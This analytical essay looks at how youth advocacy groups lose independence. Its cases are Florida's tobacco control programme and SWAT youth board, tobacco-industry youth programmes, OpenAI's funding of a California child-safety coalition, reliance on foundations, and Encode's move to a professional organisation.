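Givel and Glantz (2000), in *Failure to defend a successful state tobacco control program*, put much of the blame for the programme's cuts on the health charities that were supposed to protect it. The American Cancer Society, the American Lung Association and the American Heart Association lobbied legislators in private, published polls and asked volunteers to phone the capitol, but they would not publicly name the politicians responsible. In 1999 they celebrated the programme's results at a press conference with the state health secretary, and did not ask why the administration had fired the programme's director. Legislators could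 therefore cut a popular programme with little risk that voters would learn who had done it.

Private lobbying had some success. In 1999 the House raised its offer from zero to $30 million after the charities' volunteers started calling. In 2001 the legislature reduced a planned cut of more than $14 million to $7.5 million. Nobody tried the public approach, so its results are unknown. The closest comparison is from 2003, when the same charities told legislative leaders that they would accept no significant exemptions from a new ban on smoking in workplaces, and got a strong law. But 71% of voters had already put that ban in the state constitution, which gave the charities a much stronger position.

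Kennedy and colleagues agree with Givel and Glantz, but Glantz co-wrote both studies, so their agreement is not independent support. Curt Kiser, a lobbyist for the charities, thought they had won other laws because they never treated the governor or a committee chairman as "public enemy number one".

The charities also wanted other things from the same politicians. Their cancer research and screening programmes did well in 2003, while the anti-smoking programme collapsed. James McDonough, Bush's drug policy director, thought the charities or their lobbyists had treated the budget as a "zero-sum game". A youth group that relies on adult allies should find out what else those allies are asking for.

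More recently, Encode publicised OpenAI's subpoena and still kept working with the company. Revanur then issued a conciliatory statement calling OpenAI's success critical to American dominance. When her interviewer at 80,000 Hours suggested that she had been intimidated, she defended it as the right decision. Publicly naming an opponent does not always end the relationship, but Florida's charities were dealing with people who controlled their funding.

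Several other causes may have mattered more than the charities' caution.

A shortage of money explains little about the cuts, because the first large one came two years before Florida's revenue shortfall of 2001. Even at its largest, the programme accounted for only about 0.1% of state spending. In December 2001 it lost 20% of its budget, "far more than the budget as a whole", according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Latest Florida Budget, While an Improvement, Still Hurts Kids and Taxpayers* (2001). The deficit may have made the final cut deeper. Senator Durell Peaden, whose committee proposed ending the programme in 2003, said he had to weigh it against medical care for poor people.

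Tobacco companies gave millions of dollars to Florida politicians and parties, but Kennedy and colleagues found no direct lobbying against the programme. In 2004 the state Senate voted on whether to restore $39.1 million. Senators who voted yes had received an average of $5,118 from the industry between 1987 and 2008, and those who voted no $5,757. Peaden had received nothing. Party predicted the vote far better than donations did, since all 13 Democrats who voted were in favour and 25 of 26 Republicans were against. These figures leave out the companies' donations to the parties, most of which went to Republicans in the 1998 election cycle, so they do not rule out that money influenced the vote.

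Some health campaigners suspected that legislators wanted revenge for the workplace smoking ban, which the charities had taken directly to the voters. That could explain the 2003 cut, but not the 1999 one.

The best evidence is that when the legislature set the programme's $1 million budgets for 2005 and 2006, it also barred the programme from buying any type of advertising. Legislators who were only short of money would have had no reason to add this rule. McDonough recalled that they saw the advertisements as "anti-corporate, anti-middle-aged white males". The teenagers' veto had helped keep the advertisements sharp, which probably made the programme enemies. Chiles could protect it from them, but Bush either could not or did not want to. An aggressive campaign by the charities might have saved some of the money, but it would have faced a hostile majority.

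The programme's supporters also gave up a lawsuit too early. In June 2003 Steven Yerrid, a lawyer who had represented Florida against the tobacco companies, sued on behalf of an 18-year-old member of SWAT, the programme's student organisation. He argued that the settlement obliged the state to pay for anti-smoking work. He withdrew the case six days later, after encouraging talks with politicians, but the legislature restored none of the funding. The health secretary later promised a total of $4 million for prevention, partly taken from other health programmes. The young plaintiffs in Hawaii did better because they got the state's promises in a settlement that a court could enforce.

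### The student leader who resigned

Jacob Baime, a high-school student in Tampa, was vice-chair of SWAT's state board until he resigned in March 2003. He told Creative Loafing Tampa Bay that teenagers had been losing control since 2001, when health officials took over the advertising and shifted its message away from the tobacco industry. One campaign the officials were planning, "Walk Away", told teenagers to leave if they did not want to breathe other people's smoke. Baime said adults in the administration were manipulating SWAT's members as much as the tobacco industry was.

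This is one person's account, and the change was probably less sudden than he remembered, since Philip Morris was still complaining to the state in early 2002 about an advertisement that mocked its marketing abroad. But the records support his general point. When the state reduced the programme's staff after the first cut, it dismissed all of SWAT's young employees.

Officials could take away the student board's power without abolishing it, by no longer asking it to approve the advertisements. Florida's teenagers apparently had their veto because Chiles and his staff wanted them to have it, and the next governor's staff could ignore it. A youth board that has a veto should try to get it written into a law or contract while its supporters are still in office.

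### Why guaranteed money did not bring the programme back

In 2006 the charities asked voters to guarantee the money in Florida's constitution. They spent $5.2 million on the campaign, including $1.9 million to collect signatures, and won 61% of the vote. The amendment reserves a sum equal to 15% of the tobacco companies' 2005 payments, about $58 million a year, and raises it with inflation. The state must spend a third of it on advertising. The legislature cannot cut the money without asking voters to change the constitution again.

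The charities deliberately left the names "truth" and SWAT out of the amendment. Many legislators hated both, and the legislature still had to pass a law to put the amendment into effect. In the charities' poll, only 48% of voters supported bringing back the former programme. The charities hoped officials would revive its methods under another name, but the amendment did not require them to.

The health department hired an advertising agency with no experience of tobacco control. The department turned down a cheaper firm that had scored higher in the first round, had worked on the original campaign and proposed to revive "truth", partly because it wanted the new campaign to be "set apart" from the old one. Its researchers tested the old message only on adults, as a paragraph of text rather than an advertisement. The youngest people tested, two groups aged 18 to 24, liked it.

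An aide to the new governor, Charlie Crist, then reviewed the agency's work and rejected whatever she considered too controversial. According to the agency's founder, the governor's office removed a line about cigarettes killing more people than handguns because it might offend the National Rifle Association. Ten years earlier, in 1998, teenagers had been able to veto an advertisement that would not work on their friends.

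Peaden also got $10 million a year of the new money for a training network run from the state's medical schools, which mostly helped adults stop smoking. The charities did not fight him over it because he chaired the committee that controlled health spending. SWAT returned in some counties, but at first without a state organisation. High-school smoking had fallen by about 2.4 percentage points a year during the original campaign and by about 0.6 points a year after it ended. The new programme had not changed that slower rate by 2010.

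The guarantee had some benefits. Florida had the best-funded state tobacco programme in the country in 2013, with $64.3 million, according to *The Impact of a State-Sponsored Mass Media Campaign*. Its television advertisements were aimed at adult smokers. *Effect of a Statewide Media Campaign on Smoking Cessation Among Florida Adults* links them to more attempts to quit, and reports that adult smoking fell from 19.3% in 2011 to 14.5% in 2018, though it was also falling in the rest of the country. Voters had secured the budget, but the adults who decided how to use it spent it mainly on adults. An amendment could instead have required young people's approval for any advertising aimed at them, without naming "truth" or SWAT.

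### Youth programmes from tobacco companies

Tobacco companies had been funding their own youth smoking prevention programmes since the 1980s. *Distilling the curriculum*, a study of similar programmes from the alcohol industry, reports that the tobacco programmes usually taught that children smoke because of their friends and parents, that smoking is for adults, and that the law forbids it to minors. All of this is at least partly true, but it leaves out the companies' marketing. Calling cigarettes an adult pleasure may also make them more attractive to teenagers, as the industry's own research had found.

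The companies said they wanted fewer children to smoke. In 2001 Philip Morris said it supported effective youth smoking prevention in Florida, but objected that the "truth" campaign unfairly attacked employees of a legal business. Companies can do some things that health groups cannot, because they deal directly with shops. *Comparing effects of tobacco use prevention modalities* lists Altria's support for We Card, a scheme for checking buyers' ages, along with its grants to large youth organisations.

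In their private papers, the companies gave other reasons. Philip Morris described its wider charity and publicity programme as an effort "to change the public's perception of Philip Morris", according to *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns*. According to research cited in *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, youth programmes won the industry allies, held off new laws and gave it a defence in court. *Harmful Marketing* describes an industry campaign that supposedly helped parents keep their children from smoking. The industry introduced it in states considering limits on marketing to young people, collected endorsements from doctors and legislators, and used it to persuade politicians that they did not need to act.

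*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) reports that evaluations found such programmes either had no effect or increased youth smoking. The mixed results for "Think. Don't Smoke" suggest that the evidence of failure is stronger than the evidence of harm. A youth group that a company wants to fund can ask whether it would be free to criticise the company's marketing, a subject these programmes avoided.

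### OpenAI and the child-safety coalition

Technology companies also fund child-safety work, some of them openly. Meta and TikTok have sponsored online-safety programmes at the National PTA, an American association of parents and teachers. OpenAI's involvement in a Californian coalition was much less open.

In 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a bill on children and chatbots that Common Sense Media had co-sponsored, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. The two organisations then prepared rival ballot measures, but in January 2026 they agreed on a single one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (KQED, *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*). Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the merged measure, which would require age checks, give parents more control and ban advertising aimed at children. Its chief executive, Jim Steyer, called the compromise the strongest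 youth AI safety measure in the nation's history (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure*, 2026).

Joining forces with an opponent can be sensible, because a company that supports a measure will not spend millions to defeat it. But other child-safety groups thought Common Sense Media had given away too much. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. The coalition argued that the measure's protections were too narrow, that it would limit families' ability to sue, and that companies should not write the rules for harms they had caused. At least seven families were already suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations.

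A separate group, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, asked organisations to endorse a list of child-safety policies. Futurism's *Open Secrets* reports that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded it, and that organisers who endorsed the policies said nobody had told them this. OpenAI had pledged $10 million to the effort, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. The leader of one non-profit told reporters that the discovery left "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*.

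OpenAI's connection to the coalition was partly public. NBC Bay Area reported that the company was "joining forces" with the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. But that wording suggests somebody else had already built the coalition.

OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* argues that young people can gain a lot from AI and therefore need safe access to it, and that companies should build in safeguards instead of leaving them to parents. That position is reasonable, and OpenAI may sincerely hold it. Critics such as Fairplay, in *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026), think the company is offering half-measures to improve its image. Both can be true, because a law with real protections for children could also protect OpenAI from lawsuits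 and stricter rules.

The parallel with tobacco is limited, because an AI company can change how its chatbot treats a 14-year-old. A cigarette company could not make its product safe for children, so its youth programmes could only tell them not to buy it. Youth groups therefore have good reasons to consult an AI company about what to change. But an endorsement is valuable to a company because the public thinks it is independent, and a student group with no lawyer is probably easier to mislead than the organisations that OpenAI's coalition recruited. Before signing anything for a coalition, a youth group can ask in writing who founded it, who funds it and who wrote the text.

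### Relying on a few foundations

Most youth groups that refuse company money have to ask foundations instead, since their members can't afford to pay for staff. In 2023 several funders, including Omidyar Network and Prince Harry and Meghan's Archewell Foundation, put $2 million into a joint fund for youth groups working on technology. Foundations can support work that no company or government would pay for, and they can wait longer than a legislature for results. They also reasonably want their money to serve their goals.

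The campaign for Florida's amendment shows how a main funder can settle an argument. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids wanted to reserve 22% of the settlement money, enough to meet the CDC's recommended minimum, and the campaign's polling suggested that voters would accept it. The American Cancer Society preferred 15% because it feared the legislature's reaction. The Society provided more than 70% of the campaign's money, and the final amendment reserved 15%.

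A funder's influence is harder to detect when the funder and the group already agree. Encode's shift towards catastrophic risk brought it closer to the main concern of one of its funders, the Future of Life Institute. Revanur attributes the shift to ChatGPT, which persuaded her after friends had failed to. She is probably right about her own reasons, and foundations also look for groups that already share their views. But opponents will still raise the question of funder influence, as OpenAI did, so a group should disclose its funders before anyone asks.

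A large funder can also run short of money. The foundation behind the national "truth" campaign depended on tobacco companies' settlement payments, most of which ended in 2003. Davis and colleagues report that funding for the campaign fell by more than half from its 2001 peak.

The OpenAI Foundation makes it harder to separate philanthropy from company money. It had charitable assets of about $130 billion in January 2026, most of them tied to the value of OpenAI. Other non-profits doubt its independence, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Its grants could pay for a lot of useful work, but a youth group campaigning on AI law that accepted a grant would depend on the success of a company it may need to oppose.

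### When the members grow up

A four-year high school loses about a quarter of its pupils every summer, including any who know how the last campaign worked. The Student Peace Union disbanded about two years after its membership peaked, though turnover was not its only problem.

SWAT dealt with turnover by recruiting members young and electing its leaders. Jessica Marshall joined in the eighth grade in 1998, after hearing Baime speak at a meeting. By 17 she was leading the 2,600-member chapter in Hillsborough County, around Tampa. But the chapters still needed adult support. When the state stopped paying for a coordinator in each of its 67 counties, fewer than ten counties kept theirs. Hillsborough's members had $1,100 left in the bank. SWAT survived in places such as Pinellas County, where the head of the health department made it her first priority.

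Adult staff can keep a group's knowledge and contacts for many years. One of the few regional coordinators who stayed through Florida's worst cuts took charge of the state's youth prevention work in 2010. But staff answer to whoever pays them. Hillsborough's coordinator, Ercilia Rodriguez-Westhoff, was a state employee, so she was not allowed to lobby against the cuts that eliminated her job. A youth group that campaigns on government policy would do better to have a charity employ its adviser.

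Good advisers also know when to leave a decision to the members. In 2000 Hillsborough's teenagers were campaigning for a county rule requiring shops to keep tobacco behind the counter. Cigar companies, a powerful local industry, opposed it, and the members had to decide whether to exempt cigars. They sent the adults out of the room, argued for nearly an hour and accepted the exemption. The county passed the rule, and Baime said that more than 40 Florida counties later had one like it. Such a rule does not need millions of dollars every year, as an advertising campaign does, so it can outlast the group that won it.

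Encode chose to become a professional organisation. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that its unpaid high-school and university volunteers could get many people to call a member of Congress or act together in a particular state. But maintaining the network took a lot of work and rarely produced the political results Encode wanted. Paid staff can work on a bill for two years, negotiate its wording and then check whether the state has hired anyone to enforce it, which volunteers can't easily do around their exams.

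Another of Revanur's reasons was that she did not think she could honestly say "I am the voice of the people". Public opinion on AI is too varied, and many people have not thought much about it. Encode now works with groups that already have a position, such as parents whose children died after using chatbots, and lets them speak for themselves. This is more honest than claiming to represent a generation on the basis of a mailing list of a few hundred students.

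But when Encode gave up its chapters, teenagers lost a way to join and perhaps to influence what it asked for. The adult groups in its coalition do not necessarily know what 16-year-olds want from AI law. Qureshi also suggested that widespread public anger about AI might favour the kind of grassroots movement Encode had given up.

A professional organisation can limit this loss by giving a few young people a real decision to make. Encode could pay 20 teenagers from different backgrounds to review each bill that affects minors, and publish their objections even when Encode disagrees. This would cost far less than a national network of chapters. Their reviews would also matter more each year, because Revanur will be too old to count as a young campaigner by about 2030.
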